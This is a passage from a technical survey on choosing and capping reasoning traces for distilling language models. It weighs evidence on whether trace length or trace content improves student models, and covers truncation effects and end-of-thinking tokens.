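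With GPT-4.1-mini, the length rule raised the mathematics average by 6.7 points over random choice, far more than the 1.5-point differences between nearly identical recipes elsewhere in the project. In science, the overall gain was only 2.1 points, but the gain on the science benchmarks alone was 6.3. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano gave similar results in both subjects, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation.

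With code questions, all three versions of the rule scored 1.8 to 3.0 points lower than random choice on the code benchmarks. They still scored 0.8 to 2.5 points higher overall because of gains in mathematics and science. One possible reason for the lower code scores is that the code pool combines competitive programming with code golf, in which people write the shortest program they can. When Guha and colleagues tested these sources separately, competitive programming gave a code score of 27.5 and code golf 25.3. A rule that changed the balance between them could therefore lower the code score without choosing worse questions within either source.

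The mathematics questions all came from one source, so a change in the mix of sources can't explain the gain. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation, but selecting the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest gave only 35.5, barely more than random choice. Either the ratings were poor or response length reflects something else, such as how many steps a question needs. In *SELECT2REASON*, by contrast, a difficulty score did almost as well as length. That score came from a model trained on the student's own failures, which may be a better guide than a general rating from 1 to 10.

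### The score of 6.8

Using GPT-4o-mini to measure response length worked very badly for the mathematics questions. The student averaged 6.8 overall and 10.2 on the mathematics benchmarks. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged about 46 on those mathematics benchmarks before this training, so the training removed much of its existing ability.

A slightly worse choice of questions is unlikely to have caused such a collapse. The training run may have failed, or the filter may have selected defective questions. For example, if GPT-4o-mini repeated itself endlessly on malformed questions, those questions would have had the longest responses and ranked highest. Reading a few dozen of the selected questions would show whether they were defective.

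The same model caused no comparable damage in science or code. Guha and colleagues observe that stronger models are usually better annotators for this filter, although GPT-4.1-nano did better than the larger GPT-4.1-mini on code. A curator who adopts the rule should therefore first test it on a small training set, with the intended annotator and subject.

### How much more text do long traces contain?

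A rough calculation shows how much text the longest rule adds when the number of examples is fixed. Suppose the logarithms of the trace lengths in a pool follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curator keeps the traces between quantiles $a$ and $b$ (for the longest tenth, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$). Then

$$\frac{\text{mean length of selected traces}}{\text{mean length of all traces}} = \frac{\Phi(z_b - \sigma) - \Phi(z_a - \sigma)}{b - a}$$

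where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $z_a$ is the point with share $a$ below it. When $b = 1$, the first term in the numerator is 1.

The subsets in *Z1* suggest a realistic value for $\sigma$. The longest 33,000 of its 107,000 examples have a mean length 1.91 times that of the pool, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.73$. The shortest 90,000 have a mean length 0.70 times that of the pool, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.78$, so the next table uses $\sigma = 0.75$.

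| Examples kept | Tokens relative to an equal number of random examples |
|---|---|
| Longest 1,000 of 59,000 | 5.0 times |
| Longest 10% | 3.0 times |
| Middle 10% | 0.76 times |
| Shortest 10% | 0.21 times |

If random traces averaged 3,000 tokens, 1,000 of them would contain 3 million tokens, and the 1,000 longest would contain about 15 million. In a comparison like the one in *SELECT2REASON*, the longest tenth would contain about 14 times as much text as the shortest tenth. The actual ratios depend on the teacher and the pool, and a limit on training length would reduce them by cutting off the longest traces. Yang and colleagues set this limit at 16,384 tokens.

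Training on the longest 1,000 examples in the s1 pool gave no better results in mathematics than training on the random 1,000, even though the longest set probably contained several times as many tokens. More text therefore does not guarantee a better student. But when the longest set does give better results, the extra text may be the reason, because the student sees more reasoning steps. Training on the longest set also takes more compute, and a curator with a fixed amount could use it to train on a larger random set instead.

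### What would isolate length?

The next table shows what each experiment held constant.

| Experiment | Same number of examples | Same amount of text | One broad subject | Only correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| *SELECT2REASON*, mathematics pool | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Z1* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenThoughts | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of them also held difficulty constant. Two sets with different average lengths can't have both the same number of examples and the same number of tokens, because average length is tokens divided by examples. A thorough comparison would therefore need two random baselines, one with as many examples as the set of longest traces and one with as many tokens. It would also need to match the questions for subject and difficulty, or generate long and short traces for the same questions, as some experiments on length and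 content do.

*PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that reason before using tools, shows how to build such a control. It ranks examples by the average amount of reasoning before each tool call and compares the selected set with a random one. The random set has nearly the same number of training tokens and roughly the same mix of source datasets, tool types, numbers of calls and total lengths. If the selected set still gives better results, these features can't easily explain its advantage. A second comparison ranks examples by their total reasoning length. Two examples can have equally long reasoning before each call but different totals, because one makes more calls or ends with a longer explanation.

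A gain from removing long traces, like a gain from selecting them, may not be due to their length. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) improved its students by removing R1 traces with many changes of approach, which tend to be long. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead did not bring similar gains, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

Ranking questions by trace length is also expensive, because the teacher must first write a trace for every question in the pool. If a curator selects 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000, the teacher writes 59 traces for each one kept. OpenThoughts reduces this cost by using a cheap chat model as the annotator. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) avoids full traces. It uses the losses of a slightly altered copy of the model on the first 100 tokens of each trace to identify difficult examples, then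 uses the first 1,000 tokens to find a diverse selection. On mathematical and medical benchmarks, this method beat existing selection methods by up to 1.7% while using 91% fewer tokens.

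## Is it length that helps, or what long traces contain?

The content of long traces probably matters more than their length, but no experiment has changed one and held the other fixed. Long traces come from harder questions, supply more text, and usually include more checks, false starts and changes of method. A student model could benefit from any of these.

### Easy problems with long traces

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for length in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*. They argue that hard problems make good training data because they lead to long traces, so easy problems with equally long traces should work just as well. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets that differed in difficulty but had the same number of examples and similar trace lengths. In one comparison, each problem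 drew on four mathematical concepts, either in several easy parts or in a single hard question. In the other, each example contained either two unrelated easy problems or one hard problem.

The easy and hard sets gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the 7B student scored 13.3% when trained on multi-part problems and 10.0% when trained on hard ones, a difference of one problem in 30. The 32B student scored 33.3% whether trained on pairs of easy problems or single hard ones.

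These results suggest that difficulty matters little when length is equal, but they don't show that length matters, because neither comparison included short traces. The multi-part problems may not have been easy. The instructions for writing them call for a solution that isn't obvious and a point where the solver has to think deeply, much like those for the hard problems. Some of the hard problems may also be defective. The published example refers to "the quadratic equation" without giving one, and a teacher could write a very long trace about such a problem because it has no solution.

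Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, students trained on a few hundred problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems. This suggests that problems don't have to be hard for the student. Ye and colleagues compared 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME contests, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Changing the problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. But correct solutions to the harder problems were also longer, and past AIME problems resemble the test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from difficulty itself.

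### Four trace lengths

Shen and colleagues then varied length directly. They sorted problems of the same difficulty into four groups, with traces of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens, and trained the 32B model on 300 examples from each. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on MATH500 and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA Diamond. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of trace length $L$:

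$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2 \frac{L}{1500}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with 1,500-token traces and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. The range covers three doublings, so $b$ is about 1.8 points on MATH500 and 2 points on GPQA Diamond. Returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens adds 1,500 tokens to each trace, while going from 6,000 to 12,000 adds 6,000 for the same gain.

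The groups had equal numbers of examples, so the groups with longer traces also contained more text. The shortest group contained about 450,000 tokens and the longest 3.6 million. Training on 2,400 of the short traces would have equalised the amount of text, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Difficulty is also hard to match. If two problems have the same difficulty rating but the teacher needs eight times as many tokens for the second, the second may well be harder in a way the rating misses.

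The student trained on the longest traces also generated about twice as many tokens at test time as the one trained on the shortest. On MATH500, its correct responses averaged 4,716 tokens, compared with 2,148, and its wrong ones averaged 15,695, compared with 8,247. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning at test time.

Shen and colleagues suggest that students also learn to reason more steadily from longer traces. In wrong responses, "but" and "wait" made up about 9% of the words from the student trained on short traces and 2% of those from the student trained on long traces. In correct responses, the share was near 2% for both students. A few responses stuck in a loop of "but wait" could produce the same difference, because each would repeat those words thousands of times.

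### Long examples made by joining short ones

Shen and colleagues produced long training examples without hunting for hard problems by joining existing examples. For each of 800 examples, with a target length of 32,000 tokens, they took two mathematics problems from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000 examples and put both questions in one prompt. They joined the two traces with a sentence marking the move to the second problem, and joined the visible answers in the same way. So that the student would not learn to treat every prompt as two problems, they added 200 ordinary examples from s1.1, a successor to the s1 dataset, bringing the full set, Long1K, to 1,000 examples. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training on Long1K with other models of the same size.

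| Model | Training examples | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long1K-32B | 1,000 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 89.0 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 94.8 | 57.1 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 90.6 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 61.6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 800,000 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 55.9 | 62.1 |

Long1K-32B has the highest scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond but the lowest on AIME 2024, 14 points behind s1.1-32B. If longer training traces were the main cause of better reasoning, the benefit should be greatest on hard competition problems like those in AIME. The models also differ in their questions, teachers and training settings, so neither the higher scores nor the lower one can be attributed to length.

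Joining two traces doesn't make the reasoning about either problem any longer. The student reads the same steps as before, but the end-of-thinking token comes later. A simple control would train another student on the same problems separately. For questions $q_1$ and $q_2$ with traces $r_1$ and $r_2$, the two versions have these losses, leaving out the linking sentences and visible answers:

$$\ell_{\text{joined}} = -\log p_\theta(r_1 \mid q_1, q_2) - \log p_\theta(r_2 \mid q_1, q_2, r_1)$$

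$$\ell_{\text{separate}} = -\log p_\theta(r_1 \mid q_1) - \log p_\theta(r_2 \mid q_2)$$

Both versions contain the same trace tokens, so they have nearly the same content and total amount of text. If the joined version did better, the longer context or the later stopping point would be the likely reason. Without this control, Long1K's results could come from having 1,800 problems in 1,000 examples.

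The length target may also reintroduce problem difficulty as a factor. To reach 32,000 tokens together, two traces must average 16,000 each. Shen and colleagues note that traces this long are rare, with only 7% of LIMO's examples exceeding 15,000 tokens. Pairs that meet the target must therefore come from the longest traces in the pool, where hard problems are common.

### LIMO's five levels of quality

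*LIMO* puts the emphasis on how a solution reasons. Ye and colleagues released a second version of the paper, dataset and model in July 2025. The first version had 817 examples, chosen with a mixture of rules and language-model judgements. The second has 800, chosen from 2,125 problems that R1-Distill-32B solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. In full, its scoring rule is

$$\text{score} = 0.30\,\ell + 0.20\,v + 0.25\,e + 0.25\,c$$

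where $\ell$ measures the solution's length, $v$ the frequency of checking words such as "verify", $e$ the frequency of tentative words such as "perhaps", and $c$ the frequency of connectives such as "therefore". The three word counts are relative to length, so a solution can't raise them merely by being longer. The real influence of length may differ from its 30% weight. If the length measure varied between 0 and 1 across solutions while the checking measure varied only between 0.2 and 0.3, length could move the score by 0.30 and checking words by just 0.02.

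The second version's model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the first. Since both the problems and the solutions were selected differently, this gain can't be credited to the length term.

The first version of the paper contains a more useful experiment, which keeps the problems the same and changes the solutions. Ye and colleagues took 500 LIMO problems and gathered solutions from people and models. They sorted the solutions into five levels by judging their organisation, explanation of important steps and checking, then trained a student on each level. The table shows how much each student wrote.

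| Level | Solutions used for training | Tokens per response | Lines per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic steps, rarely any checking | 230 | 9 |
| 2 | Abbreviated, with little explanation | 445 | 51 |
| 3 | Decent organisation, some important steps unexplained | 4,956 | 376 |
| 4 | Well structured, slightly less checking than level 5 | 4,727 | 355 |
| 5 | Clear, well explained and thoroughly checked | 5,290 | 239 |

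Accuracy rose with each level, and the student trained on level 5 beat the one trained on level 1 by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 points on MATH500. Much of this could be due to length, because the level 5 student wrote 23 times as much. But the level 4 student scored higher than the level 3 student while writing 5% less, so output length can't explain that gain.

Even this step is only suggestive. People assigned the levels by overall impression, and the solutions came from different sources, so a solution's level may partly reflect who or what wrote it. The definition of quality also favours length to some extent, since a solution needs space to explain and check its steps.

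### Other selections that match the longest rule

A larger comparison selects questions, each with one trace, from a broad pool. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, used DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions from NaturalReasoning, a collection of 2.8 million questions in many subjects. Their length rule thins out short traces instead of keeping only the longest. It keeps a response of $l$ tokens with probability

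$$p = \left(\frac{l}{5000}\right)^{2.5}$$

A 1,000-token response therefore has a 2% chance of being selected, and a 2,500-token response has an 18% chance. For responses of 5,000 tokens or more, the formula gives at least 1, so they presumably all stay.

They compared this with two rules based on content. One used a Llama model to label the strategies in each trace, such as checking, backtracking or exploring alternatives, and favoured traces with five to eight different strategies. The other kept questions that R1 and an ordinary Llama chat model answered differently, treating disagreement as a sign of difficulty. The table gives averages over MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two large multi-subject tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

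| Student and training examples | Random | Long | Varied strategies | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 55.3 |

The length rule beats random choice in every row, by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the content rules usually do about as well. (The low score for disagreement at 500,000 examples may be a mistake, since two of its four benchmark scores are identical to those at 100,000.) Li and colleagues call length a tough baseline to beat, but they conclude that it is not the only cause of the gains, because the three rules select traces with different length distributions.

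The strategy rule gives the clearest evidence that content matters. The traces it selects have nearly the same length distribution as random ones, yet it beats random choice in all five rows, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. It also led by about 0.2 points with Qwen and 500,000 examples. Sampling of questions and answers adds an error of roughly 0.3 points to each difference, which is unlikely to explain the larger gaps alone. Differences between training runs could still explain some of them, since each score comes from a single trained student.

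Li and colleagues also had a model rate how much each trace rambled, from 0 to 10. With 10,000 training examples, Llama averaged 44.4 when trained on the least rambling traces, 46.4 when trained on those rated in the middle and 45.9 when trained on the most rambling. This would make sense if student models benefited from fuller reasoning but not from rambling. However, most traces had similar ratings, so the rating is a weak guide.

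The selection rule matters less than the amount of data. Training on 100,000 random examples instead of 10,000 raised Llama's average by 3.9 points, while choosing long traces at 10,000 examples raised it by 1.1.

Removing only the shortest traces can hurt performance. In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text on 583,000 traces with checked answers. Without filtering, the model averaged 55.2 on three visual mathematics benchmarks. Dropping extremely short examples lowered the average to 54.2, and filtering by difficulty lowered it to 51.3. They attribute both losses to reduced diversity of answers. This fits their earlier finding that raising the number of traces per question from one to eight increased the average from 50.5 to 55.2.

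A one-point drop could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a higher average length is better in itself. Very short examples were poor training data in *SELECT2REASON*, but some of those examples had trivial questions or empty traces.

### The shape of a trace

A direct way to study what a trace contains is to describe how it is organised. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a trace into a tree. A language model first summarises the main steps of the solution. The tool then cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the language model matches each piece to a step and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. When a piece returns to an earlier step, the tree gains a new branch.

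Jiang and colleagues then tested how well length and tree structure predict whether a trace's answer is correct. For each of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses, so guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used only length averaged 67% to 72% accuracy, depending on the model. One that used the trees was 5.6 points more accurate. The improvement was largest on MMLU-Pro, where length alone gave only 55% to 64% accuracy, and smallest on programming problems, where it already gave 76% to 85%. Traces with too many branches often had wrong answers.

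The tree classifier benefits from more than structure, because a tree also reflects how many pieces a trace has and so roughly how long it is. More importantly, a trace that reaches the right answer isn't necessarily a better training example than one that doesn't.

### Flawed traces as training data

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* shows how little the correctness of a trace can matter. A teacher model, Qwen3-4B, answered 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, students trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the correct ones. Their improvement over the untrained models was 94.7% as large. The study concludes that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem down and carrying a derivation through, and apply it to knowledge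 they already have.

Many of the wrong traces were nearly right. In one example, the teacher cancels the terms of a long product but starts the product at 2 instead of 1, so its answer is wrong. The result may not extend to traces with badly flawed reasoning.

The traces were also short, averaging 1,337 tokens, because the teacher's thinking mode was off. With thinking on, a 4B student scored 46.5% after training on correct traces and 44.4% after training on wrong ones, so the wrong traces still gave 92% of the improvement. Correct answers therefore don't seem to be the main benefit of long traces. Length may still matter, since a wrong trace can be just as long as a correct one.

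### The same questions with much longer traces

The same study comes closer to testing length by comparing traces the same teacher wrote with thinking off and on, for the same kind of questions. The traces averaged 1,337 tokens with thinking off and 9,062 with it on. A third set contained solutions from a different source, averaging 426 tokens.

The study trained students with two losses: the standard SFT loss, which is $-\log p$ for a token of probability $p$, and an alternative that is simply $-p$. Their gradients are related by

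$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

so the standard loss pushes 100 times as hard on a token with a probability of 1%. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student and loss | 426 tokens | 1,337 tokens | 9,062 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, $-\log p$ | 22.8 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, $-p$ | 37.4 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
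| Qwen3-14B-Base, $-\log p$ | 29.3 | 47.5 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, $-p$ | 43.0 | 48.4 | 48.0 |

With the standard loss, the thinking traces raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the 4B student and 8.6 for the 14B student. With the alternative loss, they lowered it by 3.6 and 0.4 points. Whether long traces help thus depends on what the student learns from them. According to the study, turning points, such as a decision to backtrack, are hard to predict, so a loss that gives little weight to improbable tokens fails to teach them.

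Even with the standard loss, the shorter traces gave the 4B student most of the improvement that the longer ones did. Its score rose from 19.1% before training to 42.8% with 1,337-token traces, which is 89% of the gain from traces seven times as long. The longer traces raised its AIME 2024 score from 12.3% to 24.4%, but lowered its score on an easier set of competition problems from 76.4% to 71.9%. They also increased its average output from about 1,500 tokens to 12,200.

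This comparison controls for the teacher and largely for the questions, but not for content. Traces written in thinking mode contain many more words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", and more of the trial and error that these words introduce.

### A decisive experiment

To separate length from content, an experimenter would start with one set of questions and one correct trace for each, then rewrite every trace in several ways:

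- **Same steps, more words:** restate each step at greater length without adding any reasoning.
- **Same steps, fewer words:** tighten the wording but keep every check and change of method.
- **More steps:** add useful checks or a second solution until the trace is as long as the wordier version.
- **Fewer steps:** remove checks and detours until the trace is as short as the tightened version.

If length is what matters, the two long versions should train equally good students, and so should the two short ones. If content matters, the versions with more reasoning should train better students, even at equal length. *LIMOPro* (2025) offers a method for the last kind of rewriting. It estimates how important each step is using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, and removes the less important steps while preserving the main line of reasoning.

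The teacher, the questions and the correctness of the answers would stay the same throughout. Versions with traces of equal length would then also have the same total amount of text, but comparing long and short versions would again require a second baseline with matching total tokens. The experimenter would also have to report output lengths and set a generous output limit at test time, so that unfinished responses aren't mistaken for poor reasoning.

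Each version would need several training runs. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs per version needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation is one point, detecting a one-point difference would take about 16 runs per version, while detecting a three-point difference would take two.

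## What happens when traces are capped or cut?

Cutting training traces off at a token limit can make a student model write more, because the cut examples no longer show when to stop. In the clearest test, a student trained mostly on cut traces used three times as many thinking tokens on AIME 2024 as one trained on whole traces, and solved fewer problems. Removing a modest part from the middle of a trace seems to do little harm. Rewriting whole traces in fewer words makes a student's outputs much shorter but somewhat less accurate.

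### Three kinds of cap

The three ways to enforce a cap are dropping long traces, truncating them and stopping the teacher at the limit. Dropping long traces, as SEER's cut-off does, leaves only complete traces but tends to remove hard questions.

Drawing more samples keeps some of these questions in the data. If 10% of the teacher's traces for a question are both correct and short enough, the question has a 10% chance of staying in with one sample and a 57% chance ($1 - 0.9^8$) with eight. But the traces that keep it in are among the teacher's shortest, so for hard questions, a cap combined with many samples works much like the shortest-correct rule.

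When the curator stops the teacher at the limit, an answer check discards the unfinished traces, along with any question the teacher can't finish within the limit. Without an answer check, unfinished traces can stay in the data. Like truncated traces, they lack an end-of-thinking token and a visible answer. The final OpenThoughts dataset, which doesn't filter answers, appears to contain some. For *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) sampled 100,000 of its examples and accepted only those that contained the end-of-thinking token.

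A teacher that adapts to a smaller thinking budget can still finish its reasoning, unlike one that is halted at a limit. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro carried out tasks on six websites. With a reduced thinking budget, it succeeded on 69% to 85% of tasks, depending on the site, compared with 64% to 79% at its default setting.

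A commercial model's thinking budget may also change how much of its reasoning appears in its traces. Lù and Reddy's student scored 24.4% on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, when trained on traces from a high-budget teacher, and 41.5% when trained on traces from a low-budget one. The high-budget traces were not longer than the low-budget ones, but Lù and Reddy suspect that the high-budget traces were more condensed and left out more of the teacher's actual reasoning.

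### How a student learns to stop

At each position $t$ in a trace, the student gives the end-of-thinking token some probability $h_t$. The chance that the trace runs past $L$ tokens is

$$P(\text{length} > L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} (1 - h_t)$$

If the per-token stopping probability $h_t$ were a constant $h$, traces would average $1/h$ tokens. An average of 7,000 tokens would mean a probability of 0.014%, and an average of 21,000 would mean 0.005%. A tiny error in this probability can therefore change output length a lot, and each training trace contains only one ending from which to learn it.

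Muennighoff and colleagues tested what happens when truncation removes many of these endings. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 s1 examples twice, once with a limit of 4,096 tokens per example and once with a limit of 32,768. The table gives accuracy, with average thinking tokens in brackets.

| | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples cut | 74% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% (20,721) | 50.0% (6,984) |
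| MATH500 | 90.0% (5,324) | 91.0% (3,268) |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.5% (6,841) | 53.0% (3,568) |

The lower limit produced longer outputs on all three benchmarks. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to the missing answers. With whole examples, the student is trained more often to move from a trace to an answer, which makes it more likely to answer at any point.

A rough count supports this explanation. The 1,000 s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, or one ending (an end-of-thinking token) per 4,700 tokens. The 4,096-token limit cuts 740 examples, which then supply 3.0 million tokens and, if each cut removes the ending, no endings. If the other 260 average 3,000 tokens, they add 0.8 million tokens and 260 endings. Endings then appear once per 14,700 tokens, making them 3.1 times as rare. The student's traces became 3.0 times as long on AIME, 1.9 times as long on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 times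 as long on MATH500.

The close match on AIME is probably luck, since a student doesn't stop at a constant rate. The cut data accurately show that most traces continue through the first 4,096 tokens, but they omit the later tokens, where most traces end. A student that carries the low early stopping rate into those later tokens will write for too long.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. If each student answered each question once, as in the project's standard evaluation, the gap is six problems out of 30 on AIME, five out of 500 on MATH500 and one out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. Some of the AIME losses may be responses that never reached an answer, because the average response length of over 20,000 tokens suggests that many hit the generation limit.

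### How many traces does a limit cut?

The same limit can be harmless for one teacher's traces and destructive for another's. Suppose again that the logarithms of trace lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the traces average $\mu$ tokens, the share longer than a limit $L$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(L/\mu)}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The table uses $\sigma = 0.75$, the value estimated earlier from the *Z1* data.

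| Mean trace length | Cut at 4,000 | Cut at 16,000 | Cut at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 35% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 71% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 16,000 | 93% | 35% | 10% |

If a teacher's traces average 4,000 tokens, limits of 16,000 and 32,000 should produce nearly identical students, because both leave almost every trace whole. If they average 16,000, the lower limit cuts a third of the traces and the higher one cuts a tenth, so the students could differ. Readers therefore can't learn much about truncation from an experiment that finds similar results at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens unless it also reports how many traces each limit cut.

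The s1 data lost 74% at 4,096 tokens, compared with the roughly 42% this model predicts. The selection method for s1 favoured long traces, so few short ones were left.

### Inserting the end-of-thinking token

Short training examples don't guarantee short outputs. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on examples of at most 16,384 tokens. The model still reached its 40,960-token limit in 60% of its responses on LiveCodeBench. One possible reason is that no training example showed it what to do if it had not found a solution after 16,000 tokens.

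Teknium and colleagues tried to teach the model to stop reasoning at a fixed point, at first 20,000 tokens. They collected 10,709 of the model's own unfinished traces, inserted the end-of-thinking token at that point and had the model write an answer. They then continued training on a mix of these examples and some of the original data. One version used standard training, which computed the loss on the whole response. The other computed it only on the end-of-thinking token and the marker that ends the response, so the model didn't learn to imitate the unfinished reasoning. In a control run, they replaced the 10,709 examples with ordinary ones from the original data.

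The table gives scores in percent. In brackets is the percentage of responses that were still reasoning after 32,768 tokens.

| Benchmark | Before | Control | Standard training | Stop tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 (28.2) | 56.5 (15.1) | 51.3 (34.0) | 35.4 (0.6) |
| AIME 2025 | 48.8 (25.9) | 44.0 (17.6) | 41.7 (34.9) | 27.3 (0.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 (18.2) | 52.6 (30.0) | 44.3 (49.6) | 55.7 (0.4) |
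| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 (60.0) | 46.0 (24.2) | 33.6 (39.7) | 41.8 (0.5) |

(The figures in brackets in the first column also appear elsewhere in *Hermes 4* with a limit of 40,960 tokens, so the true rates at 32,768 may be higher.)

Standard training left more responses unfinished than the control run did on every benchmark. Each standard training example contains 20,000 tokens of reasoning that didn't end on its own and only one inserted stop, so the model is trained far more on rambling than on stopping. Teknium and colleagues suspect that certain patterns, such as starting successive paragraphs with "Alternatively", lead to longer reasoning, and that training on these traces makes the patterns more common. They saw frequent loops and incoherent text in the data but didn't measure them.

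Training only on the stop tokens almost completely solved the length problem, but the model scored 21 points lower than the control on AIME 2024 and 17 points lower on AIME 2025. Some problems may need more than 20,000 tokens. The model may also have learned to stop too early, which wouldn't show up in the share of unfinished responses.

A limit of 30,000 tokens worked better. The model was still reasoning after 40,960 tokens in at most 0.2% of responses on each benchmark. The AIME 2024 score barely changed, from 55.0 to 55.4. AIME 2025 fell from 48.7 to 46.8, GPQA Diamond rose from 57.4 to 60.2, and LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6 to 42.5.

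The LiveCodeBench gain may not be due to the inserted stops. In the control run, continued training without them raised the score to 46.0 and more than halved the share of unfinished responses. This second stage of training allowed longer examples and included some traces of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which may have helped. Teknium and colleagues also suspect a bug in the first-stage software. The 30,000-token version has no control of its own, so the benefit of teaching the model to stop remains uncertain for code. Teknium and colleagues considered this training unnecessary for their 70- and 405-billion-parameter models.

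Inserting the end-of-thinking token whenever a response reaches the limit requires no extra training. Muennighoff and colleagues do this with s1-32B, which then gives its best answer so far. Teknium and colleagues found that their original model could also answer from an unfinished trace. They didn't compare this approach with their trained model, so it is unclear whether the training achieves more than a limit at test time would.

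Learning one fixed stopping point also seems easier than following a stated budget. When Muennighoff and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt, s1-32B kept to it in only two of five tests. They report that the model couldn't count tokens reliably even after being trained to.

### Training on the first half

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) found that cutting the ending off every training example hurt students much less than the s1 result might suggest. They kept only the first half of each training sequence, counting the question, trace and visible answer together. Across 30 combinations of models, datasets and benchmarks, these students reached an average of 91% of the accuracy of students trained on full sequences. Training time and memory use both fell by about half.

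The students were 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, and the benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025. The next table shows the average result for each training dataset. It also shows how far through the sequence the correct answer first appears on average, as judged by GPT-5.1 on 100 examples from each dataset.

| Training data | Examples | Answer first appears | Accuracy kept |
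|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | 40,000 | 43% of the way | 97% |
| Llama-Nemotron | 16,000 | 56% | 93% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 8,000 | 42% | 91% |
| Synthetic-1 | 16,000 | 41% | 90% |
| Sky-T1 | 8,000 | 54% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the first half of a trace is usually enough because it contains most of the reasoning that leads to the answer, while the second half mainly checks and repeats it. The low figure for Sky-T1 fits this explanation, but the high figure for Nemotron does not, since its answers appear latest. The amount of data may also matter. Accuracy fell least with the largest dataset and most with one of the two smallest.

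When Chen and colleagues trained on the second half instead, the students did much worse. The second half starts in the middle of an argument, without the question or the early steps, so its tokens are harder to predict and probably less useful to imitate.

The 91% figure is too high for most curators to expect. Chen and colleagues trained their students to match both the tokens the teacher wrote and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In a test on one pair of models and one dataset, students trained on half-sequences with ordinary SFT kept 74% of full accuracy on AIME 2024 and 80% on AIME 2025, compared with 86% and 88% for the combined method.

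The percentage also includes accuracy the student already had before training. Suppose a student scores 10% before training, 20% after training on full traces and 18% after training on half-traces. The student trained on half-traces reaches 90% of the full-trace accuracy but gets only 80% of the improvement.

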